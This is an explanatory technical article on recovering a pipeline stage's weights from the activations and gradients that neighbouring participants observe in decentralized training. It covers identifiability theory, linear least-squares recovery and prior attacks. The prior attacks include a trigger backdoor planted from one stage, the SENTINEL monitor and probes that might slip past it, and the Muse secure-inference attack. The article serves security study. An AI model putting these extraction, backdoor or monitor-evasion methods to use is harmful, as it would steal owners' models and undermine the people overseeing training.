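# Recovering a neural network layer's weights from its observed inputs and outputs

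## Pipeline training and what a neighbouring stage observes

Model extraction means reconstructing a machine-learning model by observing its behaviour, without access to its internals. Usually, an outsider queries a complete model through a public interface and trains a copy on the answers. But many owners can also train one model together, each keeping a part of it on their own machine. The machines pass the inputs and outputs of these parts to each other, so a participant who records enough of them may be able to reconstruct a part that belongs to someone else.

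A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them arithmetically using adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, and outputs a new list. Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model first converts each token to a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and every later layer turns that vector into another. The vector that represents one token at a given point in the network is called an activation. Most language models repeat a single unit, the transformer block, many times. Each block has an attention part, which mixes information from earlier tokens in the sequence into the current one, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

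Training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token better. In the forward pass, the network computes its predictions, and a loss function combines the errors into one number, the loss. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first, computing gradients, which are the rates at which the loss changes as each quantity in the network changes. Gradients with respect to the weights determine how to update them, while gradients with respect to the activations are used to compute the gradients in the layer before. Each update of the weights is a training step. The weights stay fixed between updates, so an observer can pool data from all the tokens processed in that interval.

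### What crosses a stage boundary

A large model may not fit in the memory of one graphics card. Pipeline parallelism divides it into groups of consecutive layers, called pipeline stages, and places each stage on a different machine. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Pluralis Research, used this method over the open internet to train Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model. The run lasted 40 days, with the help of 330 outside machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards. The model had 32 transformer blocks in seven stages, with six blocks in each of the first and last stages and four in each of the other five.

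Data moves through such a pipeline in micro-batches, which are small groups of token sequences. The first stage turns the tokens into activations and sends them to the next stage. Each later stage applies its own layers and passes on the resulting activations, until the last stage computes the loss. The last stage then sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations it received. The stage before it uses this to compute the gradient for its own input and sends that back in turn, and so on to the first stage. Each stage also computes the gradients for its own weights, which it does not send to other stages. In Pluralis-8B, each micro-batch was one sequence of 4,096 tokens, and each training step used 2,048 micro-batches, or about 8.4 million tokens.

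Each participant holds only some of the model's layers, and neighbouring stages exchange activations and activation gradients but not weights. This keeps the full model secret only if nobody can compute the layers a participant doesn't hold from the traffic between stages.

Secrecy matters here largely for economic reasons. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), which proposes to keep changing the coordinates in which neighbouring stages communicate, argues that contributors can recover the cost of training only if the finished model is unavailable outside the protocol. It measures protection as the computation an attacker needs to obtain an equally good model, divided by the computation that went into training the original. Extraction can therefore remain possible as long as it takes enough computation. The paper starts from the threat of a participant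 who leaves and rejoins under new identities until they have held every stage, but a neighbour who can calculate a stage's weights would not need to hold that stage.

### Who sees which numbers

A stage i in the middle of the pipeline receives activations x and outputs activations y = f(x; θ), where θ is the stage's weights. In the backward pass, it receives ∂L/∂y, the gradient of the loss L with respect to its output, and sends ∂L/∂x to the stage before it.

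| Party | Input x | Output y | Gradient received, ∂L/∂y | Gradient sent back, ∂L/∂x | Weights θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of stage i−1 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Holder of stage i+1 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Two-sided observer (controls both neighbours) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Relay that carries traffic between stages | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Holder of stage i | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

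The holder of stage i−1 has stage i's inputs but not its outputs, and the holder of stage i+1 has the outputs but not the inputs. An observer on both sides has complete input-output pairs, the usual data for fitting an unknown function, and the gradients entering and leaving the stage further constrain the same weights. Nobody outside stage i sees the values between its layers. If the stage contains four blocks, the observer knows the input to the first and the output of the fourth.

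The relay in the table existed in Pluralis-8B, where the workers that held the stages never sent activations directly to each other. A process that Avraham and colleagues call a trainer carried each micro-batch from stage to stage and kept the activations from each boundary for the backward pass. It held no weights but received the inputs and outputs of all five middle stages. The run had 745 trainers, so each relayed fewer than three sequences per training step on average. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, the Pluralis-13B run of September 2026 replaced the central trainers with peer-to-peer routing. When machines pass activations directly to each other, an observer needs a machine on each side of the target stage to see both its inputs and its outputs.

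Recovering the weights also requires observing the same tokens entering and leaving the stage. Large runs keep several copies of each stage, called data-parallel replicas, which process different data. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of connecting them. In a fixed grid, a given replica of stage i always exchanges data with the same neighbours, so whoever controls those neighbours sees all of its inputs and outputs. Under stochastic routing, each micro-batch goes to whichever worker is available, so a machine before stage i and a machine after it handle only some of the same micro-batches.

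The middle stages of Pluralis-8B had a median of about 15 workers each. If an attacker ran one worker in the stage before a middle stage and one in the stage after it, and if for simplicity all workers received equal shares, one micro-batch in 225 would pass through both, or about nine sequences per training step. Those nine would be spread over the 15 replicas of the stage in between, leaving around 2,500 tokens per step for any one replica. Outsiders could join only the five middle stages, so only three stages could have had outsiders on both sides. The overlap is much greater in a smaller swarm. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports a 2026 run with 16 stages of three replicas each, where two machines, one on each side of a stage, would have shared about one micro-batch in nine under the same assumption.

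The replicas of a stage in Pluralis-8B had slightly different weights. Each worker updated its weights from its own data, and every 20 steps the workers of a stage averaged 5% of their parameters, so averaging all of them took 400 steps. An observer who pooled tokens from several replicas would therefore be combining data from slightly different functions. The division among replicas would matter less if their weights were identical, because observations of any replica would then be equally useful.

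The observer must still work out which recordings of x and y belong together. Timing would narrow the candidates. The content should help too, since a transformer block adds its result to the incoming activation instead of replacing it, so y keeps some resemblance to x. Because attention mixes tokens, the observer has to line up whole sequences in their original order. How reliably this would work in a busy swarm is an open question.

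So far the observer has been passive, recording what ordinary training produces and altering nothing. Security researchers call such a party honest but curious, and its behaviour on the network is indistinguishable from that of an honest participant. However, it is limited to the inputs that the training data happens to produce. The holder of stage i−1 could gain far more control by sending an activation constructed to make the response informative, while a partner at stage i+1 records the output. But stage i will treat the constructed activation as training data and compute weight gradients from it, so the probe disturbs the weights it is meant to measure.

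A monitor may also detect probing. SENTINEL, by Dolatabadi and colleagues, puts trusted verifier machines between stages to keep running averages of activations and gradients and flag workers whose messages deviate too far from them. In tests against sabotage, it reached F1 scores (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) above 90%, and more damaging attacks were easier to catch. A probe that resembled a normal activation might well go undetected. The verifiers see the inputs and outputs of every stage they guard, so participants have to trust whoever runs them not to misuse this data, as well as to flag workers correctly.

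### A running example

Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, is a convenient size for calculations. Its weights are public, so nobody has a reason to extract them, but its blocks have the same general design as those of much larger models. A copy of its configuration on Hugging Face lists 16 blocks, a width of 2,048 (the number of values in each activation) and a feed-forward width of 8,192. Attention uses 32 parallel heads of size 64, which share eight sets of keys and values, and there are no bias terms. A copy of Meta's parameter file, also on Hugging Face, gives the same width, heads and number of blocks.

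| Part of one block | Shape | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output matrices | 2 × (2,048 × 2,048) | 8,388,608 |
| Key and value matrices | 2 × (2,048 × 512) | 2,097,152 |
| Feed-forward matrices | 3 × (2,048 × 8,192) | 50,331,648 |
| Normalization gains | 2 × 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Total | | 60,821,504 |

One block thus has 60.8 million parameters, more than four fifths of them in the feed-forward part. Suppose a stage consists of this one block and a micro-batch consists of four sequences of 1,024 tokens, which gives 4,096 activations, as many as in a Pluralis-8B micro-batch. Single-block stages are realistic because Cruz gives one transformer block as the smallest share that a participant in the network behind Orion-100B can host. If a stage has several blocks, the observer has more unknown weights to recover from the same traffic.

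Each micro-batch then puts 4,096 × 2,048 numbers (about 8.4 million) into each of the four streams in the table of observers. At 32-bit precision, that is about 34 megabytes per stream, which an ordinary computer can easily store. Real training runs over the internet compress this traffic, by a factor of 100 in Pluralis-8B and 64 in Orion-100B. We initially leave compression out of the running example.

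### Published attacks on pipelines

Published attacks on pipeline training have so far targeted the training data and the model's behaviour, not a neighbouring stage's weights. In *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025) reconstructed private text from activations that one stage passively recorded. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden trigger from a single stage.

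The reconstruction, known as activation inversion, relied on access to the public model that was being fine-tuned. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned well-known models split across six pipeline stages, with the attacker at the third. The attacker ran public text through the original model to collect pairs of text and activations, trained a second model to turn activations back into text, and applied it to the recorded activations. With GPT2-XL, this recovered 62% of the private email addresses exactly. The attack worked because fine-tuning had changed the early layers' activations very little. An attacker would not have this advantage with a model trained from scratch.

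Ersoy and colleagues split the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B into four stages and gave the attacker the second. Before the run, the attacker trained a corrupted version of that stage. During the run, it added the difference between the corrupted and original weights to the real stage in small portions. Afterwards the model answered 94% of unsafe prompts that contained the trigger word, and more than 60% even after further safety training. The attacker changed only its own layers but knew the starting weights of all the others. That is a fair assumption when fine-tuning an open model, but it also means that a neighbour's weights are already mostly public. Keeping weights secret matters more when participants train a new model from scratch.

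The closest precedents for copying someone else's layers come from split learning, in which a client and a server each hold some of a network's layers. In *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021), the attacker was the server, which received the output of the client's layers but not their input. Besides that output, the server knew only the layers' architecture. It guessed an input and a set of weights, then adjusted them alternately until the output matched. When the client held a single layer, the copy classified handwritten digits with 97.45% accuracy, compared with 98% for the original.

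In *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023) studied malicious clients that try to copy the server's layers. The clients knew what they sent to the server and received gradients in return. When the server held five layers of an image classifier, the clients obtained a copy with over 90% accuracy, less than two points below the original, but the attacks failed badly when the server held many layers. When the model was being trained from scratch, the returned gradients were also inconsistent, because the server's weights kept changing between queries.

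Both studies used small image models and judged the copies by accuracy, which is a looser test than agreement on every input. The attacker in UnSplit is the server, which corresponds to stage i+1, while the attackers in Li and colleagues' study are clients, which correspond to stage i−1. An observer at both stages would combine the two records and would not need to guess the input.

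## What it means to recover a layer

The split-learning attackers wanted copies that classified images about as well as the originals. An observer with complete input-output pairs can try to make a closer copy, and the amount of data needed depends on how closely it must match the original.

The most ambitious aim is to recover every weight exactly as it is stored. A more modest aim is to recover the effective parameters, which are the combinations of weights that the layer's input-output behaviour determines. A weaker aim still is functional equivalence, where the copy may use any weights but must give the same output as the original on every permitted input, including inputs that ordinary text never produces. The weakest aim is to match the original on the inputs that occur in use, and such a copy may be wrong on any other input.

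In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, security researchers Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between copies that perform the same task, copies that compute the same function, and recovery of the parameters. They count parameter recovery as complete even if the recovered parameters differ from the originals in ways that don't change the function.

Agreement on test inputs is weak evidence that an attacker has the right parameters. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) rebuilt small classifiers from their predicted labels, with some help from the true weights and hidden values. On the two smallest networks, the copies agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 held-out inputs. One step of the attack determines which side of its boundary each neuron is active on. That step became less accurate without access to the true weights, but the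 final agreement stayed high.

Agreement in use is enough for someone who only wants to run the finished model, provided it extends somewhat beyond the recorded data. In a copy assembled from several recovered stages, each stage after the first receives the slightly wrong outputs of the stage before it, and these may lie outside that data. Functional equivalence would remove this risk. Running the model doesn't require the stored weights, which cannot be determined from behaviour alone.

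### Different weights, same output

A small layer is enough to show why. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A hidden ReLU neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by an input weight, adds a constant called the bias, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by an output weight. Two such neurons might compute

y = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 5·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

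At the input (2, 1), the first neuron contributes 9 and the second 10, so y is 19. Swapping the two neurons rearranges the stored matrices but leaves the sum at 19. For a feed-forward part with 8,192 hidden neurons, the number of equivalent orderings has more than 28,000 digits.

Rescaling a neuron's weights can also leave the output unchanged. If the first neuron's input weights grow from (2, −1) to (20, −10) and its output weight shrinks from 3 to 0.3, it still contributes 0.3 × 30 = 9. Any bias must grow by the same factor as the input weights. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that reordering works with any nonlinearity, but continuous scaling needs one that is positively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. ReLU has this property. Tanh does not, but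 it gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so a tanh neuron can reverse the signs of all its weights.

Flipping the signs of a single ReLU neuron's input weights, bias and output weight generally changes what it contributes to the output. With input weights (−2, 1) and output weight −3, the first neuron above would contribute 0 at (2, 1) instead of 9. Flipping the signs of the input weights and bias keeps the boundary between off and on in the same place but swaps its two sides, so an attacker who has found the boundary must still work out which side is active.

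Attention allows larger changes. Each attention head turns an activation into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the scores determine how much of each token's value goes into the result. Suppose a query is (1, 2) and a key is (4, 1), which gives a score of 6. If we change the weights to add each query's first component to its second and subtract each key's second component from its first, the query becomes (1, 3), the key becomes (3, 1), and the score is still 6. In general, we can multiply the query projection by any invertible matrix without changing the scores if we multiply the key projection by the matrix's inverse transpose, because the scores depend only on the product of the two projections.

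The same trick works between values and the output projection, which maps each head's result back to full width. Suppose a value is (3, 1) and the two rows of the output projection are (1, 0) and (2, 5). The head contributes 3·(1, 0) + 1·(2, 5) = (5, 5). Adding the value's first component to its second gives (3, 4). Then subtracting the second output row from the first gives (−1, −5) and (2, 5), and the contribution is still (5, 5). *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only the product of the value and output projections is identifiable from the attention output.

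No record of inputs and outputs, however long, can distinguish between such versions of a layer. The activation gradients that neighbouring stages exchange can't either, because identical functions have identical derivatives. But this holds only while the weights stay fixed. A ReLU neuron with one input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3 computes the same function as one with weights of 20 and 0.3. If both are active on an input of 1 and receive the same small update by plain gradient descent, the product of the weights changes about 31 times as much in the second neuron. Watching a layer change during training could therefore reveal something about its scaling, though not the order of its neurons. Someone who goes on training an equivalent copy with different scaling may get a different model.

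### Counting the effective parameters

Effective parameters are what remains after removing these freedoms. In Zheng, Chen and Dong's *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (2026), the effective parameters of an attention head are its query-key product and its value-output product, with the normalization gains folded into both. These products, together with the effective feed-forward weights, reproduce the block's output on every input.

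Llama 3.2 1B, the running example, has two features that affect the count. The first is rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. In the example above, a quarter turn of the query relative to the key gives a score of 7 with the original weights but 8 with the altered ones, so that change is no longer allowed. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that the only query-key changes still allowed are scaled rotations of coordinate pairs. For a head of size 64, this leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. Rotary encoding doesn't restrict the value-output changes. The second feature is that query heads share keys and values in groups of four. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses these symmetries to compress models, points out that all heads in a group must share the same value-output change.

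Unlike a ReLU layer, the feed-forward part multiplies its input by two matrices, applies a smooth nonlinearity to one result, and multiplies the two results elementwise. A third matrix maps the product back to full width. Each hidden neuron still has one free scale factor, because multiplying its weights in the matrix without the nonlinearity by any nonzero number and dividing its weights in the output matrix by the same number leaves the layer's output unchanged.

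| Source of freedom in one Llama 3.2 1B block | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| Value and output projections (8 × 64²) | 32,768 |
| Query and key projections (8 × 64) | 512 |
| Scale of feed-forward neurons | 8,192 |
| Normalization gains | 4,096 |
| Total | 45,568 |

Subtracting these from the block's 60,821,504 weights leaves 60,775,936 effective parameters. The symmetries make it impossible to recover the exact stored weights, but they reduce the number of unknowns by less than 0.1%. The calculation assumes that the weights have no coincidences that create more redundancy. *Functional Dimension of Feedfoward ReLU neural networks* (2022) shows that the amount of redundancy in ReLU networks varies with the weights.

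### When behaviour determines the effective parameters

Identifiability theorems prove that, under stated conditions, any two networks with the same behaviour differ only by the known symmetries, so no other change to the weights leaves the behaviour the same.

*Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (Fefferman, 1994) proves that the exact outputs of a tanh network of any depth on every input determine the number of layers, their widths and all the weights, up to the order of the neurons and reversals of sign. Fefferman and Markel's *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* gives the conditions. All weights and biases must be nonzero, no two biases in a layer may have the same absolute value, and the ratio of two weights leaving the same neuron must not be a fraction with a small denominator, with the cutoff set by the layer's width. Randomly chosen weights and biases satisfy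 these conditions.

The proof extends the network to complex-valued inputs, where tanh has poles, points at which it becomes infinite. The poles of a first-layer neuron are evenly spaced, and their spacing and position give its weight and bias up to sign. Poles of the second layer cluster around those of the first, and the same happens at each later layer, so the pattern also gives the depth. The proof establishes uniqueness but does not provide a practical attack, since an observer has only finitely many rounded outputs at real inputs.

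For ReLU networks, the evidence about the parameters comes from folds, the places where the output changes slope because a neuron switches on or off. First-layer folds are flat, while those of later layers can bend where they cross folds from earlier layers. Phuong and Lampert (2020) used these folds in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* to study networks with a single output whose layers never get wider from input to output. For every such architecture, they constructed a network whose parameters can be identified from its behaviour on a bounded region, up to reordering and scaling of neurons, if a negligible set of networks of the same shape is excluded.

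That establishes that identifiable networks exist, but not that they are typical. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that networks with extra symmetries fill a region of nonzero volume in the space of weights, so they are not just freak cases. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) found in experiments that extra symmetries in randomly initialized networks become more likely with depth and less likely with width and input dimension. On that evidence, a stage with one wide layer should be easier to identify than a stage with many.

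*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2021) later gave conditions that apply to a particular network. Each neuron's boundary must pass through the region of observed inputs, and its switching must affect the final output. The conditions also exclude arrangements in which folds from later layers could be mistaken for first-layer folds. The weight matrix of each hidden layer must have full row rank, so no hidden layer can be wider than the layer before it. The feed-forward part of a transformer does not meet this last condition. In the running example, it widens from 2,048 to 8,192.

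Their counterexample for a widening layer has two inputs and three hidden neurons:

y = ReLU(2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

The three sets of input weights add up to zero, so all their signs can be reversed without changing the neurons' total contribution. At (1, 3), the original neurons contribute 6, 0 and 0, and the reversed ones contribute 0, 2 and 4.

However, widening does not always cause this problem. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) gives the exact condition under which a network with one hidden layer, of any width, can be identified from its behaviour on some bounded set of inputs. The network must be irreducible and have no twins, which are neurons that share a boundary. Multiplying each neuron's output weights by its input weights gives a matrix, and the network is irreducible if these matrices do not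 sum to zero over any group of neurons. In the counterexample, the matrices of all three neurons sum to zero. In a ReLU layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, about 4.2 million entries of the summed matrix would all have to be zero, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

Stock and Gribonval also proved that if there are no twins and every neuron has some nonzero input and output weights, a finite set of inputs is enough to distinguish the true weights from all nearby alternatives except rescaled versions. For a ReLU layer with the running example's dimensions, their upper bound is about 16.8 million inputs. They leave open how to choose the inputs without knowing the weights.

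Tran and colleagues show that the only symmetries of attention without rotary encoding are reordering heads and inserting invertible matrices, provided that every projection has full rank and no two heads have the same query-key product. Almost all weights meet these conditions.

All these results concern networks whose outputs match exactly, and a near match is much less informative about the weights. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a sequence of networks can approach the zero function while every set of weights that produces them grows without limit. A copy can therefore produce nearly the right outputs even if its parameters are far from the true ones.

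### Neurons and directions that the data cannot reveal

**A neuron that never switches.** If a ReLU neuron is off for every recorded input, it contributes nothing and its weights could be almost anything. If it is always on, it acts as a linear function, and the observer can learn the combined effect of all the always-on neurons but not their separate weights. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give the example ReLU(x + a) − a, which equals x for every positive a when x is at least 1. Outside that range, the output can depend on a. At x = −3, it is −1 for a = 1 and −3 for a = 5.

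Whether this matters depends on why the neuron never switches. In a transformer block, normalization limits the size of the vectors that enter the feed-forward part. If a neuron's boundary lies beyond that limit, no permitted input can separate its weights from the rest, as Zheng and colleagues note. The observer can't recover the stored weights but can still make a functionally equivalent copy. If the neuron is silent only because the right input has not come up, the observer misses some effective parameters and the copy is not functionally equivalent. It matches the original in ordinary use but could lack a response to a rare language or to a hidden trigger like the one Ersoy and colleagues planted.

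**Two neurons with the same boundary.** The neurons 2·ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(3x − 3) both switch at x = 1, and together they equal 5·ReLU(x − 1). An observer can recover the total of 5 but not how the two neurons divide it. If two neurons share a boundary but are active on opposite sides of it, the boundary may not show in the output at all. In an example from Stock and Gribonval, ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(t − x) + t equals x whatever the value of t. In both cases, the neurons' original weights can't be recovered, but a copy with fewer neurons can match the function on every input. The loss would matter only to someone who wants to continue training, because two neurons with different output weights can move to different boundaries, which a single merged neuron can't reproduce.

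**An input direction absent from the data.** Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every recorded activation. Input weights of (2, 1) and (3, 0) then both give 3x₁, although on the input (1, 0) they give 2 and 3. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) calls this input-nullspace invariance, meaning that weights can change along a direction the inputs never take without affecting any output on that data. In the running example, one such direction in the input to the feed-forward part leaves 16,384 numbers undetermined, one for each row of the two matrices that read the input.

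When the observed inputs lack some direction, the copy can be expected to match the original layer only on similar inputs. That may be enough if the copy is used on the same kind of data. The missing weights may also matter little, since plain gradient descent never adjusts weights along a direction that was absent throughout training. But when several recovered layers are combined, small errors in an earlier layer can push activations into the missing direction, where the copy's response is only a guess. Setting the undetermined part of the weights to zero at least keeps the copy from amplifying those errors.

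## Linear layers and the number of tokens they require

The easiest layer to recover is a linear one, which only multiplies each activation by a matrix of weights. An attacker who obtains the layer's inputs and outputs can find its weights by solving linear equations. No practical pipeline stage is a single linear layer, but nearly all the weights of a transformer block are in linear layers.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Its output is the sum of the rows of its weight matrix W, each multiplied by the corresponding number in the input activation. An observer sees that (1, 1) produces (2, 3) and that (2, 1) produces (5, 4). Subtracting the first observation from the second shows that (1, 0) would produce (3, 1), which is the first row of W. Subtracting that row from the first output, (2, 3), gives the second row, (−1, 2), so the two tokens determine all four weights.

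Let each row of X be an observed activation with d numbers, and each row of Y the corresponding output with m numbers, so that Y = XW. If two matrices W and W′ both fit the data, then X(W − W′) = 0. If X has full column rank, Xv = 0 only when v = 0, so W = W′. Otherwise, some nonzero v satisfies Xv = 0, and adding any multiple of v to any column of W leaves Y unchanged, so infinitely many matrices fit the data.

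X has full column rank exactly when it contains d independent activations, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The observer can then calculate W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. The number of outputs doesn't affect how many tokens this takes. Each column of W has d unknown weights, and each token gives one equation for every column, so the same d tokens are enough to solve for all of them.

A bias requires one more token. If the layer in the example above also adds the bias (10, 20), the two outputs become (12, 23) and (15, 24). Their difference still gives the first row of W, but the observer can't separate the second row from the bias. A third observation, that (1, 2) produces (11, 25), determines both. In matrix form, the observer appends a 1 to every activation and treats the bias as an additional row of W, so d + 1 of the extended activations must be linearly independent.

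Llama 3.2 1B has no biases, so if the observer could see the input and output of the query matrix, 2,048 independent activations would determine its 4.2 million weights. The same number would determine a feed-forward matrix with 8,192 outputs and 16.8 million weights. One micro-batch contains 4,096 activations, twice as many as either of these matrices requires. The feed-forward matrix that maps 8,192 numbers back to 2,048 would require 8,192 independent activations, or at least two micro-batches.

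For the query matrix and one micro-batch, the calculation takes around 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds. The observer doesn't have to store the recordings, because XᵀX and XᵀY are sums over tokens and can be updated as the traffic passes. The token counts in this section assume exact values and use only the forward pass. Errors in the recordings can increase the number of tokens needed, while the activation gradients supply further equations.

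An attacker who can choose the inputs has an even simpler method, which is to send (1, 0, …, 0), then (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on. Each reply is one row of the hidden matrix. Zhang, Zheng and Bao (2025), in *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model*, try to prevent this in a service where users run a public language model themselves and a server keeps only the private matrices added by fine-tuning. They propose adding noise and returning results only modulo a fixed number. They relate the difficulty of recovering the weights to a well-known hard problem in cryptography, but acknowledge that a model may not train successfully with the settings the proof requires.

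With exact values, any d independent activations work as well as these special inputs, so a two-sided observer doesn't need to send conspicuous probes. Knowing that W has a simple structure doesn't help much either. The fine-tuning matrices in Zhang and colleagues' service are products of two thin matrices, so they have far fewer free parameters than full matrices of the same size. A passive observer still needs d independent activations, because the weights along an unobserved direction can change without breaking that structure.

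### When the activations miss some directions

If the two tokens in the first example had been (1, 1) and (2, 2), with outputs (2, 3) and (4, 6), the observer would know only that the two rows of W add up to (2, 3).

The usual choice in this situation is X⁺Y, where X⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of X. Of all the matrices that fit, it has the smallest sum of squared weights. Here both its rows are (1, 1.5). For the new activation (5, 5), it gives the correct output, (10, 15), but for (1, 0) it gives (1, 1.5) instead of (3, 1).

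At any size, the pseudoinverse solution exactly reproduces W's output for the part of an activation that lies in the span of the recorded inputs, and ignores the rest. The ignored part is zero or small when the new data is similar to the recorded data. The observer can calculate this part for any new activation without knowing W, and so can tell when the copy is unreliable.

If the activations in a micro-batch spanned only 2,000 of the 2,048 directions, the query matrix would have 48 × 2,048 undetermined numbers, about 2.3% of the total. Each later token with a component outside the known directions would reduce the number of missing directions by one. A shortfall in one micro-batch may therefore only delay recovery, provided that the weights stay fixed and the missing directions eventually occur.

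Long and colleagues reach the same condition in their analysis of attacks on a pipeline whose coordinates keep changing. The attacker tries to recover the bridge matrix, which converts activations from the coordinates used at one time to those used at another. With matching activations from both times, the attacker can solve for the matrix uniquely if the activations have full column rank. Otherwise there are infinitely many solutions, and Long and colleagues expect a good one only when the activations are close to full column rank.

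Some experimental evidence suggests that very different matrices can act alike on a model's own activations. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) trains matrices that translate a model's intermediate activations into predictions of its final output. A translator whose learned part was restricted to 64 directions came within 7% of an unrestricted one on the paper's measure of prediction error. Cutting the unrestricted translator down to 64 directions raised the error by 54%, so the restricted translator was not just a compressed version of it. The paper attributes this to the matrices needing to agree only on activations the model produces. However, this comparison lets the matrices differ more than the pseudoinverse does, because it also ignores differences in the translated activations that don't affect the predictions.

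### How close transformer activations come to full rank

The singular values of X measure how strongly the recorded activations extend along each of d perpendicular directions. If a singular value is zero, the activations don't extend along that direction at all. A small nonzero singular value still allows exact recovery from exact data but magnifies errors in the recordings.

The most relevant measurements are of the residual stream, the running activation to which each part of a transformer block adds its result, because this is what crosses a stage boundary. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million activations from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In both the residual stream and the feed-forward outputs, all the singular values were more than 1% of the largest, so no direction was missing. In the attention outputs,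 only 74.7% of the singular values passed that threshold.

They also calculated the effective rank, which equals the full width when all the singular values are equal and falls as they become more uneven. It was around 90% of the width for the residual stream and feed-forward outputs, and around 60% for attention outputs. This difference appeared across layers, datasets and several model families. The lower effective rank of attention outputs doesn't directly limit an observer at the stage boundary, because the block adds these outputs to a residual stream that already varies in every direction.

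Before calculating these figures, Wang and colleagues subtracted the average activation and removed rare, extreme activations. An observer of a linear layer could do the same. Subtracting the averages from both X and Y leaves W unchanged and loses one token's worth of information. The observer can also discard any token, because the others still give valid equations.

The sample size is a bigger difference. Ten million activations can span directions that 4,096 miss, especially if the 4,096 come from only four texts. At the input to the first block of Llama 3.2 1B, every occurrence of a token has the same activation, because the model adds no position information at that point. A micro-batch of ordinary prose probably contains fewer than 2,048 distinct tokens, so a single micro-batch would leave some directions unobserved at that input. Attention then mixes in the context, so repeated tokens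 have different activations at later boundaries.

*Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) reports a similar pattern in transformers that forecast numerical data. The inputs to their first attention layer vary in few directions, and the nonlinear layers raise the rank of the activations with depth. For the middle stages of a language model, one micro-batch may well be enough to recover the weights in exact arithmetic, but the large-sample measurements don't establish this. Those measurements also come from trained models, and activations could vary less early in training.

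Other papers that describe transformer activations as low-rank often use a different measure, so they don't necessarily conflict with these results. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) finds a low stable rank for the queries, keys and values in every layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. If one singular value is 100 and the other 2,047 are all 1, the stable rank is only 1.2, but the effective rank is about 1,730 and the exact rank is 2,048, so an observer with exact data could recover every weight. A low stable rank makes activations easier to compress, but it doesn't show that any direction is missing.

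Some pipelines deliberately restrict the activations. *Subspace Networks* (2025) reduces traffic between stages by making the output matrices of all blocks write into the same small set of directions. The activations lie entirely within those directions once the token and position embeddings (the vectors that represent each token and its place in the sequence) are subtracted. An observer who has only this reduced signal therefore gets a rank-deficient X, however many tokens they record. But the blocks work on activations that include the embeddings. An observer who knows the embeddings and which token each row represents can add them back and may recover many of the missing directions.

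### Attacks on secure inference

The closest tested precedents come from secure inference, where a client wants a prediction from a server's model without revealing its input, and the server must keep the model's weights secret from the client. In many protocols, the linear layers are computed on encrypted data, and the two parties compute the nonlinear layers jointly. Between layers, each party holds a random-looking share of every intermediate value, and the two shares add up to the true value.

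These protocols were designed for parties who both follow the rules. In *Muse* (2021), Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues showed that a dishonest client could cancel the effect of ReLU. If a hidden value is −3, ReLU would normally replace it with 0. But the client can add 10 to its share, so that ReLU receives 7 and returns 7, and then subtract 10 from its share of the result to restore the −3. Doing this throughout the network turns it into a linear system, and the client can solve for the weights from its queries and the model's numerical outputs.

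The attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that used only the model's ordinary inputs and outputs. In their conference slides, *MUSE* (2021), Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues add that it recovered the weights exactly and that the resources it required depended on the number of parameters, not the depth. They describe the tested networks as 100 times deeper than those in the earlier attack. However, Chen and Fan, in *SEEK* (2022), list maximum depths of ten layers for Muse and four for the earlier attack.

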